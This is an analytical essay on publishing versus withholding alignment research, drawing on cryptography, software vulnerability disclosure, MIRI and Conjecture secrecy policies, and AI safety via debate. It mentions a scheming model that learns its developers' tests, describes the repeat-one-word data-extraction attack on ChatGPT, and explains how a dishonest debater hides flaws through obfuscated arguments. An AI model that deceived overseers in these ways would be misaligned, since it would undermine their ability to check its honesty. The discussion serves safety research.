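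Kerckhoffs's principle also depends on the assumption that an enemy will get hold of the method. That was a safe assumption for army cipher machines and millions of police radios. It is less safe, at least for a time, for a training recipe that stays on a few computers inside a company. But if a model is scheming, it is also an adversary, and it may learn how its developers train and test it from published papers or from the training itself. A version of Kerckhoffs's principle would then apply. The method should still work on a model that knows all about it, and the developers should rely only on secrets they can easily replace, such as the questions in a test. As with ciphers, this is advice about design and does not require anyone to publish.

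Skipjack is probably the closest parallel to the choice between publishing and withholding the honesty method. Brickell and colleagues said that the cipher's strength did not depend on secrecy, but gave other reasons for keeping it classified. One was that publication would reveal techniques NSA used elsewhere. Another was that outsiders could use the published cipher to build devices with all of its protection and none of the police access. Anyone who had the researcher's recipe could likewise try to keep the faster training and drop the honesty. In most arguments about secret ciphers, publication threatens only the users of a weak design, but here a design that worked could also do harm if people misused it. The government had a closed panel review Skipjack and allowed it to publish its conclusions, and the panel did fairly well on the narrow question it had time to study.

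When SIKE was broken, NIST could drop it with little harm because it was still a candidate and other schemes were available. An organisation that finds a flaw in its cipher can often switch to another, although messages that an enemy has already recorded may remain exposed. With a badly aligned AI system, it may be too late to switch. Finding flaws early is therefore more valuable for alignment than for ciphers, but alignment also can't build up a record of harmless failures as cryptography did.

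Some people would apply cryptography's habits to alignment even where its tests do not fit. *Show me what you've broken*, an entry on the online reference site Arbital, takes its title from Schneier, who said people should demand this of anyone claiming to have a secure design. In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, advises people who want to show competence in alignment theory to expose demonstrable flaws in existing proposals before trying to solve the whole problem. A commenter doubted that this holds even for most of modern cryptography. The commenter considered ciphers a special case because "we couldn't break it" is generally the best anyone can say for them, while people can say much more in other areas, including alignment. The reply was that people in computer security win great prestige by breaking widely used systems, and that the field begins with learning how to do it.

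The commenter has a point about proofs. For many cryptographic schemes, researchers can prove that breaking the scheme would require solving a particular mathematical problem. But the main evidence that the problem is hard is again that people have tried and failed to solve it. An alignment theorem depends on its conditions in the same way. The reply explains how cryptographers earn trust, but it does less to show that the same test would identify good alignment researchers. Someone who is skilled at making today's models misbehave may have no special insight into systems that do not exist yet.

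Even so, Yudkowsky's advice suits an author who is unsure whether to publish. The researcher could attack other people's published honesty methods and report what she finds without releasing her own method. Her readers would learn whether she is good at spotting flaws, and she might discover that her method shares some of the flaws she finds.

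## Measurements of vulnerability disclosure

Someone who finds a flaw in a published honesty method has to decide whom to tell first. People who find software flaws have faced the same choice for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something the program's owner didn't intend, such as read stored passwords. The vendor, which is the company or project that maintains the program, usually fixes the mistake by sending users a change to the code, called a patch.

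### Silence, full disclosure and deadlines

Someone who finds a software flaw and tells nobody protects users only until somebody else finds it. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes all the details immediately, so users and attackers learn about the flaw on the same day. Many researchers turned to full disclosure in the 1990s because vendors ignored their private reports. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and usually sets a date for publishing the details, whether or not a patch is ready. Without a date, a vendor that doesn't want to pay for a patch can keep the finder waiting indefinitely.

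The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has acted as a go-between for people who find software flaws and the vendors since 1988. A finder normally approaches the vendor first, and turns to CERT if the vendor doesn't answer or the flaw affects many vendors. CERT assesses the report, passes the details to the vendors and publishes after 45 days, whether or not there is a patch. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing an established standard.

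Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to patch a flaw, or seven if attackers are already exploiting it. If the patch comes out in time, the team waits another 30 days before it publishes technical details, so that users can install the patch. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces the vendor, the product and the deadline within a week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details. The early notice is mainly for companies that build the affected code into their own products and often pass on the patch late. Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding flaws, joined the trial.

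Other organisations have changed their rules because AI finds so many flaws. In June 2025 OpenAI left its disclosure dates open-ended by default because it expected its models to find more flaws, and more complicated ones, that would take longer to fix. Anthropic's 2026 policy for flaws found by Claude keeps a 90-day limit and normally allows about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, ended its cash rewards for reports because worthless AI-written reports were taking up the maintainers' time.

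Disclosure deadlines are set on the assumption that the vendor can deal with a report in time. A volunteer who receives 200 valid reports in a week can't fix them all in 90 days, so a strict deadline would make some flaws public before they were fixed, even though nobody had neglected them. Having no fixed deadline avoids this but reduces the pressure on vendors that could have moved faster.

### Whether disclosure speeds up patching

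Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, measured how disclosing a flaw affects how soon vendors patch it. They combined records from CERT and SecurityFocus, which ran a public database of flaws, and estimated the chance that a vendor that had not yet released a patch would release one at a given moment. Disclosure raised that chance nearly two and a half times. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects released patches faster than companies that kept their code private.

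The flaws that became public were not chosen at random. If finders tended to publish when a patch was nearly ready, disclosure would look more effective than it was. Project Zero's figures are consistent with the study's but have no comparison group. Vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, compared with about 80 days three years earlier.

Disclosure also helps attackers. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang studied attacks on decoy computers. When a vendor patched a flaw that had not been made public, attacks on it rose sharply and then gradually declined. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and many users are slow to install it. The researcher with the honesty method would have a similar problem if she published only a repaired version of her checker, because a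 capable reader could work out much of the training recipe from the repair.

### Whether finding flaws makes software safer

Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, questioned whether well-meaning people should look for flaws at all. Let C₁ be the harm that attackers do after a flaw becomes public, while users are still installing the patch. Let C₂ be the harm they do in secret if they find the flaw first. If a well-meaning finder discloses the flaw, the harm is C₁. If the finder stays silent, attackers later discover it with probability p, and the flaw eventually becomes public anyway. Disclosure does less harm if

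p(C₁ + C₂) > C₁

If secret attacks would do as much harm as public ones, p has to be more than 50%. If they would do four times as much harm, p only has to be more than 20%.

Disclosure could have a further benefit if the number of flaws is limited and each discovery leaves fewer to find. Rescorla examined government records of flaws in several operating systems to see whether flaws in the same release were discovered less often as it aged. He found no clear decline, even though he tried to choose assumptions that favoured finding one.

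In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) did find a decline in reports of old flaws. They studied OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security, and traced 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years to the versions that introduced them. About 62% had been there from the start of the study, and the rest came in with new code. Reports of the old flaws declined slowly, as half of them took at least 2.6 years to be reported.

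These results are consistent with each other if searching for flaws slowly improves unchanged code, while new code keeps introducing more flaws. An alignment method resembles both kinds of code in some ways. Reviewers could gradually remove the mistakes in the honesty method's checker, but whenever a company applies the method to a more capable model, the method may fail in a way that no earlier model could have revealed.

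### How often two people find the same flaw

Rescorla's p depends on rediscovery. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure it and reached very different results.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of flaws unknown to the vendor) that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. They checked which of the underlying flaws other people had since found and made public. This happened to about 5.7% of the flaws in the group's stock in a typical year, and to less than 1% in a typical 90-day period.

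*Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, used more than 4,300 records of flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. It estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are reported by more than one party within a year. For Android, the figure reached 20% within 90 days.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of flaws. The private group kept unreported flaws worth turning into exploits, and these were probably harder to find than average. Many people search Android and Chrome for flaws to earn rewards, often with similar tools. The studies also counted different events. Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only if it became public, so they would have missed one by a spy agency that kept it secret. Herr and colleagues could count a second private report to the vendor, but people stop reporting a flaw once it is patched, so they missed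 later rediscoveries. Neither figure is therefore a general rate for all software.

The difference is large enough to reverse a decision. If the chance of rediscovery is a constant ρ per year, a secret lasts at least t years with probability (1 − ρ)ᵗ, and the average wait for rediscovery is −1/ln(1 − ρ) years.

| Chance of rediscovery per year | Still secret after five years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
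| 5.7%, from Ablon and Bogart | 75% | 17 years |
| 15%, the lower estimate from Herr and colleagues | 44% | 6 years |
| 20%, their higher estimate | 33% | 4½ years |
| 50%, for illustration | 3% | 17 months |
| 86%, for illustration | Less than 0.01% | 6 months |

Suppose the finder of a flaw would otherwise stay silent for five years, and secret and public attacks are equally harmful. At the lowest rediscovery rate, there is a 25% chance that someone else finds the flaw in that time, which is below Rescorla's 50% threshold and favours silence. At 20% a year, the chance is 67%, which favours disclosure. These probabilities somewhat overstate the case for disclosure, because not everyone who rediscovers a flaw is an attacker.

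For the honesty method, the rediscovery rate limits m, the number of months by which publication brings faster training forward. With the first set of invented values in the break-even condition, publishing was better if m was less than about six. If rediscovery takes six months on average, the chance of it happening within a year is 86%, more than four times the highest yearly software estimate in the table. There is no comparable measurement for alignment ideas. If they were rediscovered only as often as software flaws, secrecy would delay faster training by years, and the researcher would have good reason to withhold her recipe. But her idea may be much easier to rediscover than an obscure flaw, because companies have a strong commercial reason to look for cheaper training.

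AI may raise the rate of independent rediscovery in both software and alignment, because people who give similar models the same problem are likely to get some of the same answers.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, within months of each other (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies had been testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and no patch to a single program can remove them. The companies reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

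The public first heard about the discoveries on 2 December, from two official statements that were hard to reconcile. *NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office say AI firms disclosed* (Robinson, 2026) compares them. In the first, NSA, the White House's cyber office and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". In its own release, NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. It told operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers, and warned that adversaries were already storing encrypted messages to read later. Neither statement named a company or an algorithm.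 Robinson points out that both could be true, because a threat that isn't immediate can still be serious for secrets that must last for decades.

The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery, which it had learned of from its American partner through classified channels, was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, would not name the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to NSA. He did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery, and the centre kept its existing timetable, under which the most important systems should move by the end of 2030.

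The New York Times reported on 3 December that NSA had gone further in private. Its sources said the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to halt their cryptography research, and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likened the situation to "a secret regulatory regime". NSA disputed such accounts on 8 December (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies did not mention a pause in their joint statement. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and added safeguards to stop models from helping to develop new attacks. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

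Those dates would be useful evidence on rediscovery, but the companies did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses, or how far apart in time. If they had found the same weakness within weeks of each other, it would probably not stay secret for long. Finding two different weaknesses would be less informative about how soon a third party would find either.

#### What leaked out anyway

Outsiders found clues in the official advice. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography code for the programming language Go, looked at which algorithms NSA wanted replaced most urgently. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common basis for secure web connections, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). He also reasoned that the attack needed no quantum computer, because a quantum attack would not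 be a significant threat without a big advance in building such machines, and NSA had mentioned none. Neither the agencies nor the companies confirmed his conclusions.

Bostrom described this hazard, in which a general idea lets a capable reader work out more. The government could hardly avoid it, because operators need a list of which systems to replace first, and attackers can read that list too.

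Other people guessed from less information. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed but couldn't give all the details, and advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA, the other main method in use, were affected. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes online fears that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), by a specialist journalist, linked the warning to papers Anthropic had published two days earlier on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. The companies later said the two were unrelated.

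The lattice papers, which describe a theoretical quantum attack, allow a rough comparison with the secret findings because Anthropic released them openly in the same week. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) notes that by 4 December outside cryptographers had assessed the work as interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. The public had to rely on the word of people who had seen the secret findings. The comparison is slightly unfair to secrecy, because the lattice work's lack of practical threat both made it safe to publish and allowed readers to be quickly reassured.

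Soghoian's main concern is that a rushed migration would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems offline. He also notes that NIST published only a short statement that named no algorithms, while the people who knew the details were, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy. NSA's advice surprised Schneier (2026, *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*) because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. Weaknesses in a new algorithm can take years to find, as with SIKE, which was public for eleven years before anyone broke it. An operator who knew how bad the old weakness was could weigh it against the risk of an unknown weakness in the replacement. Without the details, operators have to trust that NSA has weighed the two correctly.

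That trust is harder because NSA both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, so a weakness in common encryption is both a danger and an opportunity for it. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew, which only people with access to classified information could answer. If it did, an earlier warning could have allowed a slower and cheaper migration. The question is reasonable because IBM kept differential cryptanalysis secret for sixteen years after talks with NSA, though that precedent doesn't show whether NSA knew in this case.

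#### Goldwasser's argument

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts some secrecy about discoveries but opposes slowing down the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) calls responsible disclosure essential for discoveries that threaten systems in use, particularly when people need time to assess them and put remedies in place. But she argues that a pause in research would not stop adversaries from making mathematical discoveries, which can't be assumed to stay within one country or a few AI companies. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

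Her argument against a pause is strongest when others are likely to rediscover the same thing, and the two companies' separate findings give it some support. The argument would be weaker if the discoveries had depended on models that nobody else could build for years. The companies cited her article in their statement, but they have an obvious interest in continuing their research.

Goldwasser's distinction helps with the honesty method but doesn't solve the whole problem. The researcher can keep testing her method privately, and might learn whether honesty carries over to matters the checker can't verify. But while further research on a cipher mostly shows defenders what to replace, every successful private test of the honesty method also produces a better recipe for fast training, which someone could steal or a colleague could take to another company.

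### Who could fix an alignment proposal

Coordinated disclosure depends on someone who can fix the flaw and a deadline for making it public. The December case only partly met these conditions. Standards bodies can retire a weak algorithm, but everyone who uses it must then replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, but they announced no date for publishing the weaknesses. If CERT's 45-day deadline had applied, NSA would have had to request CERT's exception for changes to a standard to delay publication further.

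| Question | Ordinary software flaw | Weaknesses of December 2026 | The honesty method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can provide a remedy? | The vendor | Standards bodies, and then everyone who uses the affected systems | The researcher or a reviewer might repair the checker, but nobody can undo the faster training |
| When does silence end? | On a fixed date, under CERT or Project Zero | No announced date | Whenever the researcher chooses |
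| What else might the recipient do? | Delay the patch | NSA could use the weaknesses to read messages | A company could adopt the fast training and ignore the honesty |

The closest match in AI is a flaw in a model that a company already offers to the public. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever eventually made it print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and published 90 days later. They warned that blocking such requests would stop their particular attack but leave the memorised text in the model. Many alignment failures are likely to be similar, in that the company can suppress the symptom quickly but only new training could remove the cause, if anything could.

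*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system for reporting flaws in AI models. People who test the models would follow agreed rules and report flaws in a standard form that lets others reproduce and rank them. AI companies would accept reports about many kinds of harm besides security, and would promise not to sue or ban anyone who tested their models in good faith. Because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's, a coordinating centre would pass each report to every company affected.

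If a company were already using the honesty method, this system would suit an outsider who discovered that the company's model misreports its reasoning. The company could change the checker or withdraw the model, and the coordinating centre could warn others using the same method. Arora and colleagues' results suggest that a deadline would help, since the company might otherwise put off an expensive retraining. The outsider could describe the failure in full without revealing the recipe.

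Vulnerability disclosure doesn't suit a researcher who has a new proposal but no known flaw to report. AI companies are best placed to test her method, and could repair the checker before everyone else saw it, as a software vendor would. But unlike a vendor told of a flaw in its own product, a company that received her method would gain from it, because it could train its next model for a third less. Telling several companies at once would keep any one of them from gaining a lead, but it would also give hazardous information to the organisations best able to act on it. A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, has less commercial interest. It could examine the method and coordinate reviewers, but each company would still have to retrain its own models.

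The publication date is also harder to choose. In software, the harm from publication falls as users install the patch, but the faster training method would stay just as useful to careless developers. The researcher could treat the two parts of her work separately. She could give reviewers 90 days to examine the honesty results, then publish those results with every failure the reviewers had found. A condition makes more sense than a fixed date for publishing the training method. If another team announced the same speedup, her silence would no longer delay anything, and she should immediately publish what she knew about the method's flaws, because other people might be about to rely on it.

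For that condition to work, she needs to be able to prove what she knew and when. She could publish a cryptographic hash of her paper, a short string computed from the text that reveals nothing useful about it but would change if a word were changed. When she later released the paper, anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that she had written the paper by the date she published the hash. If many alignment researchers who withheld ideas did this, they could eventually compare dates and estimate how often, and how soon, others found the same ideas, though only for ideas whose authors eventually came forward.

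## Alignment research kept private and proposals corrected in public

In 2018 MIRI stopped publishing most of its alignment research. Two years later its leaders lost hope in their main private project, and outsiders still know very little about it. Over the same period other researchers published alignment proposals, some of which turned out to have serious faults. Both cases concern alignment itself, so they don't depend on a comparison with ciphers or software flaws, though neither is a controlled test of secrecy.

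### MIRI's private research

From 2014 MIRI worked on a public list of mathematical questions, such as how a system should reason about itself or about a world larger than it is. Its staff called their aim "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. MIRI (2018) gave the example of infinity. Even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about it, but a student today can avoid their mistakes because Georg Cantor and others worked out clearer concepts and passed them on. MIRI hoped to clarify concepts like "optimization" in the same way, before anyone built an AI system powerful enough for the confusion to be dangerous.

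In 2017 MIRI began new lines of research with the same aim but much more programming. One was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, which gradually adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors. The alternative had to be as widely applicable and produce systems that people could understand and direct, but it did not have to be faster or cheaper. Another was to look for parts of thinking that could be transparent without returning to old-fashioned programs made of hand-written rules. A third was to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into a computer environment. The researchers wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language closely tied to mathematical logic.

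MIRI gave almost no further technical detail. In *On MIRI's new research directions*, a discussion of the announcement, one reader wondered what an alternative to neural networks and gradient descent would look like.

Some staff hoped this work would eventually make it possible to attack every basic alignment problem. They also admitted that, for now, people would have to judge its progress mostly by abstract arguments, with little support from demonstrations. This made it close to what Carlsmith calls conceptual research. Few outsiders could have reviewed it well, but for the same reason the researchers' own confidence was weak evidence that they were right.

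#### Reasons and costs

MIRI gave five reasons for keeping results internal by default:

- It was in a hurry to reduce the risk of human extinction.
- Half-formed ideas would be of little use to other people. The physicist Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism, but most scientists could wait until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations.
- Researchers would make faster progress if they didn't have to explain and defend their intuitions to a wide audience.
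- Insights about alignment might lead to insights about capabilities, and researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about this.
- Even when such a worry turned out to be silly, it was better to examine it before releasing an idea to the world than before mentioning it to a colleague.

Only the last two reasons concern danger. The others would apply equally to a harmless project whose staff disliked writing papers, so MIRI's policy is only partly about keeping dangerous information secret.

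MIRI also listed five drawbacks to the policy. It would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, outsiders would make slower progress without its insights, and it would get less feedback from them. Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support, and keeping secrets would create social and practical burdens. MIRI planned to offset some of the harm to recruitment and wasn't very worried about slowing outsiders down, since few of them seemed to use its ideas. It expected the other three drawbacks to take full effect, but still thought the policy would speed up its research considerably.

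The policy didn't apply to everyone in the same way. One researcher whom MIRI funded kept publishing nearly everything and avoided lines of work that seemed likely to increase risk. This is an alternative to secrecy for researchers who can recognise a dangerous direction early, but MIRI argued that they often can't.

#### "Largely failed"

In December 2019 MIRI still thought it was making steady progress on the new research, though it was disappointed by the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's update (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. They thought they were moving too slowly, given how soon advanced AI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research and others looked for new approaches. Many of them, including Soares, still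 had some hope in the underlying theory.

MIRI continued its older research and the 2017 programme on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022 while it looked for a better plan. In 2024 it said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It had less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the public and politicians had taken warnings about AI more seriously than it expected. Its main policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. One staff member publicly disagreed with the change, arguing that MIRI could contribute more through research in the longer run.

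### What outsiders cannot judge

Soares did not know whether the project had failed because his team carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Another team might succeed with the same plan if it was good but badly carried out, but should avoid it if the theory was wrong. MIRI does not appear to have published a technical account of the project, so a researcher who has the same idea today might spend three years finding out what MIRI already knows. Similarly, the designers of the FEAL cipher unknowingly left it open to an attack that IBM had kept secret.

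Outsiders also can't judge whether the secrecy was necessary. MIRI guessed that most people would see the research as only of academic interest, and it did not expect its new methods to classify pictures any time soon. But it feared that the ideas might lead to something dangerous five or ten years later, and nobody can say how likely that was without access to them.

Outsiders also cannot estimate the quality of MIRI's private work from what it published, because MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole. In 2020 the public work included Cartesian frames, a mathematical way to describe where an agent ends and its environment begins, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one has considered. One alignment researcher outside MIRI, who knew its publications well, could say only that the private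 programme had involved Haskell programmers.

A sceptic discussing donations to MIRI pointed out that an organisation may publish nothing because it has nothing publishable, or because its staff enjoy believing that they have exciting secrets. MIRI's later admission of failure counts somewhat against both suspicions, but donors had little evidence to judge by before then. MIRI still received about $6.4 million in 2020, more than two-thirds of it from Open Philanthropy, a large funder that had supported it for years. Secrecy therefore did not prevent fundraising, at least for an organisation with an established reputation. An unknown researcher would probably find it much harder to raise money for a secret method.

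### Secrecy between colleagues

Jessica Taylor worked as a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, when the secrecy was beginning. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor (2021) wrote that many colleagues had secret projects and that she learned almost nothing about them. MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to talk to an executive instead, who could put people with similar projects in touch. Taylor also wanted to publish an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, but people discouraged her, saying that discussing the question openly might make it arrive sooner.

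Two months later, in *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor added that the secrecy rules hid the information people needed to judge whether the rules were necessary. If so, some of MIRI's own researchers, like outsiders, could hardly check an estimate of danger because they didn't know which ideas it was about.

Soares replied that he believed Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them. But he recognised some of the conversations and thought she had misunderstood him. For example, she had taken him to be saying that MIRI must carry out one plan for using advanced AI, when he had offered it as his best concrete idea at the time, without much confidence in it. He didn't discuss the rule against asking about projects in his short reply.

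Some people said that MIRI's secrecy rule made little sense between colleagues, since its staff were the people who understood the dangers. Others replied that many ordinary organisations keep projects secret from some of their employees, and that a researcher might find it simpler to say nothing than to remember what was allowed. A more specific objection was that the rule mainly concealed who had a secret project, and knowing that would tell an outsider almost nothing about how to build AI. MIRI could have let people say that they had a secret project without saying what it was.

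Taylor had a severe psychiatric crisis in October 2017 and considers the secrecy one of several causes. In a reply to her account, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander blamed other influences but admitted that he lacked hard evidence for all of his points. Taylor rejected his explanation. Published comments can't establish what caused an illness. Her description of the rules is more useful evidence here, though it is one person's memory of events four years earlier.

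Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer who joined MIRI later, described a milder problem. He enjoyed working there, but some of what he wanted to do didn't seem to work "behind closed doors" because he needed much more feedback from outside. So he spent much of his time on related problems that he could discuss in public. This was one of the drawbacks MIRI had predicted, and Kmett could limit it because Soares gave him a lot of freedom to choose his work.

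#### A later project with its own estimate of the risk

A small team at MIRI tried private research again from September 2022, loosely mentored by Soares. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Kwa, 2023) is an inside account of the project. The team worried mainly that a way of thinking it hoped to learn from Soares, if good for both alignment and capabilities, might spread through the alignment community to companies such as OpenAI. It worried less about any particular result. Kwa later concluded that the team had too little evidence for this concern and "should have shared more".

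When a reader asked what evidence there had been, Kwa very roughly estimated a 15% chance that the ideas were useful for capabilities. Kwa put the chance that useful ideas would spread at perhaps 15% if the team was careful, and 50% if it talked to many people but published nothing. The total risk is the product of the two chances.

| Chance that the ideas are useful for capabilities | Risk if the team is careful | Risk if it talks to many people |
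|---|---|---|
| 45%, Kwa's view earlier in the project | 7% | 22.5% |
| 15%, Kwa's view afterwards | 2% | 7.5% |

Silence reduced the risk by only about five percentage points on the later figures, compared with about 16 on the earlier ones. Kwa had become less confident in some of the team's methods, so the ideas seemed less dangerous. This may often happen in new private projects, because members tend to be most impressed by their ideas, and most afraid of spreading them, before testing them. But the figures are guesses, and even a small chance of greatly speeding up dangerous AI could outweigh the benefit of extra feedback.

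Soares replied that he had only thought some of his ideas might speed up capabilities, and was not confident that any particular one would. He also said he had made the confidentiality agreement with the team's leader, Vivek Hebbar, so the others were supposed to follow Hebbar's judgement about what to share, not Soares's. He suspected that this had never properly reached the rest of the team. If he is right, the team may have been more secretive than anyone intended.

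### Conjecture's written rules

A written policy could prevent such misunderstandings. Conjecture, the AI company whose definitions of "secret" and "private" appeared earlier, published its internal rules in 2022 and asked for criticism. The rules cover only information that could speed up the most advanced AI, such as code or theories that make training faster, and even the fact that Conjecture is using a faster method that someone else has already published. They would clearly cover the researcher's honesty method.

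Conjecture has a third level, public, for projects that anyone may know about. Each secret or private project has an access document that names the people or groups who know about it and any details they may share more widely. The information-hazard coordinator knows about every secret and private project. Connor Leahy, the chief executive, held this role. Employees may say that they have a secret project but nothing more about it, which is the milder rule MIRI's critics had suggested.

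Anyone could ask Leahy to make a new project secret, and he had to agree unless he could show that the case was complicated. Releasing information was much harder. A secret project could become private only if all its members and the coordinator agreed. Making a private project public required the unanimous agreement of its members and the support of a strong majority of trusted people outside the company. When Conjecture published the policy, it had not yet chosen these people, but it was considering Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth. These rules guard against the unilateralist's curse, in which one person releases information that the others would withhold, but they also let a single member block publication that the others support.

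Conjecture justified the access lists with simple arithmetic. If 30 people are each 95% reliable and act independently, the chance that all of them keep every secret is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. The table compares such figures with the chance that the same people would find a flaw in a proposal, if each detects flaws at the 25% rate found in the 1998 trial of medical reviewers.

| People who see the proposal | Nobody leaks, 99% reliable | Nobody leaks, 95% reliable | Nobody leaks, 90% reliable | At least one finds the flaw |
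|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 86% | 73% | 58% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 59% | 76% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 35% | 94% |
| 30 | 74% | 21% | 4% | More than 99.9% |

The reliability figures are illustrations, since Conjecture had not measured how well its staff kept secrets. If they are roughly right, five to ten reviewers would find most flaws at a moderate risk of a leak. Thirty reviewers would find few additional flaws, and a leak would be much more likely. The last column is accurate only if the reviewers have no blind spots in common, but employees of the same company probably share several.

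Some of the rules would also make review worse. By default, members of secret and private projects were to share information in conversation and avoid writing it down where possible. A reviewer who only hears a proposal described can't go through it line by line, or return a month later to a step that seemed odd. If an outsider at a social event describes an idea related to a secret project, the employee may find out how far the outsider has got but must say nothing about the project. So if the secret team had already discovered why the idea fails, the employee couldn't tell the outsider.

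Conjecture did not expect perfect secrecy, and its policy aims mainly to prevent accidental leaks rather than to defeat spies. The policy notes that people who feel stressed or isolated are more likely to reveal something. It suggests giving everyone some work that isn't secret, and perhaps letting a trusted friend know about a project in outline.

It is hard to say how well any of this worked. Under Conjecture's rules, most employees weren't supposed to know how many secret projects existed, so outsiders have no way to count the successes, failures or leaks. The company did publish some research, including an early report on sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool, in December 2022. In 2023 it turned to "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build capable AI that reasons in steps people can follow. Built In's company profile, *Conjecture*, describes a 17-person firm offering this approach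 to large businesses. Like MIRI's leaders, Leahy has moved towards policy. He stepped down as chief executive in 2026 and is now a director of ControlAI, which campaigns about the risk of extinction from AI.

### AI safety via debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, published *AI safety via debate* in 2018. They proposed training two AI systems to argue about a question in front of a human judge, who rewards the one that provides the most true and useful information. Someone who can't solve a hard problem may still be able to judge one small step in the solution. Irving and his colleagues hoped honesty would be the winning strategy, because if one system lies, its opponent can point to the lie.

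A theorem gave them some reason for this hope. A judge with limited time who checks a proof can settle the problems in a class called NP. With two perfect debaters helping, the same judge can settle those in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is far larger. They also ran a small experiment in which a program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them.

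The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In December 2020, about two and a half years after the proposal, Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* what can go wrong when debaters lack it. At OpenAI they had been running debates between people, many about difficult physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could give a long argument containing a mistake that neither side could locate. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong but couldn't say which step to reject.

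Factoring gives a simple example. Suppose that N is the product of two enormous primes. A fast test can show that N isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater argues that N is prime because no number in the lower half of the range of possible factors divides it, and no number in the upper half does either. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater has to guess which. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen half in two, and the honest debater has to guess again. The chance of guessing correctly k times in a row is (1/2)ᵏ, which is less than one in a million when k is 20, so in most of these debates the judge ends up looking at a small claim that is true.

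Here the honest debater could show the judge the fast test, but many questions have no such test. The judge can't reject all long arguments either, since some true conclusions need them.

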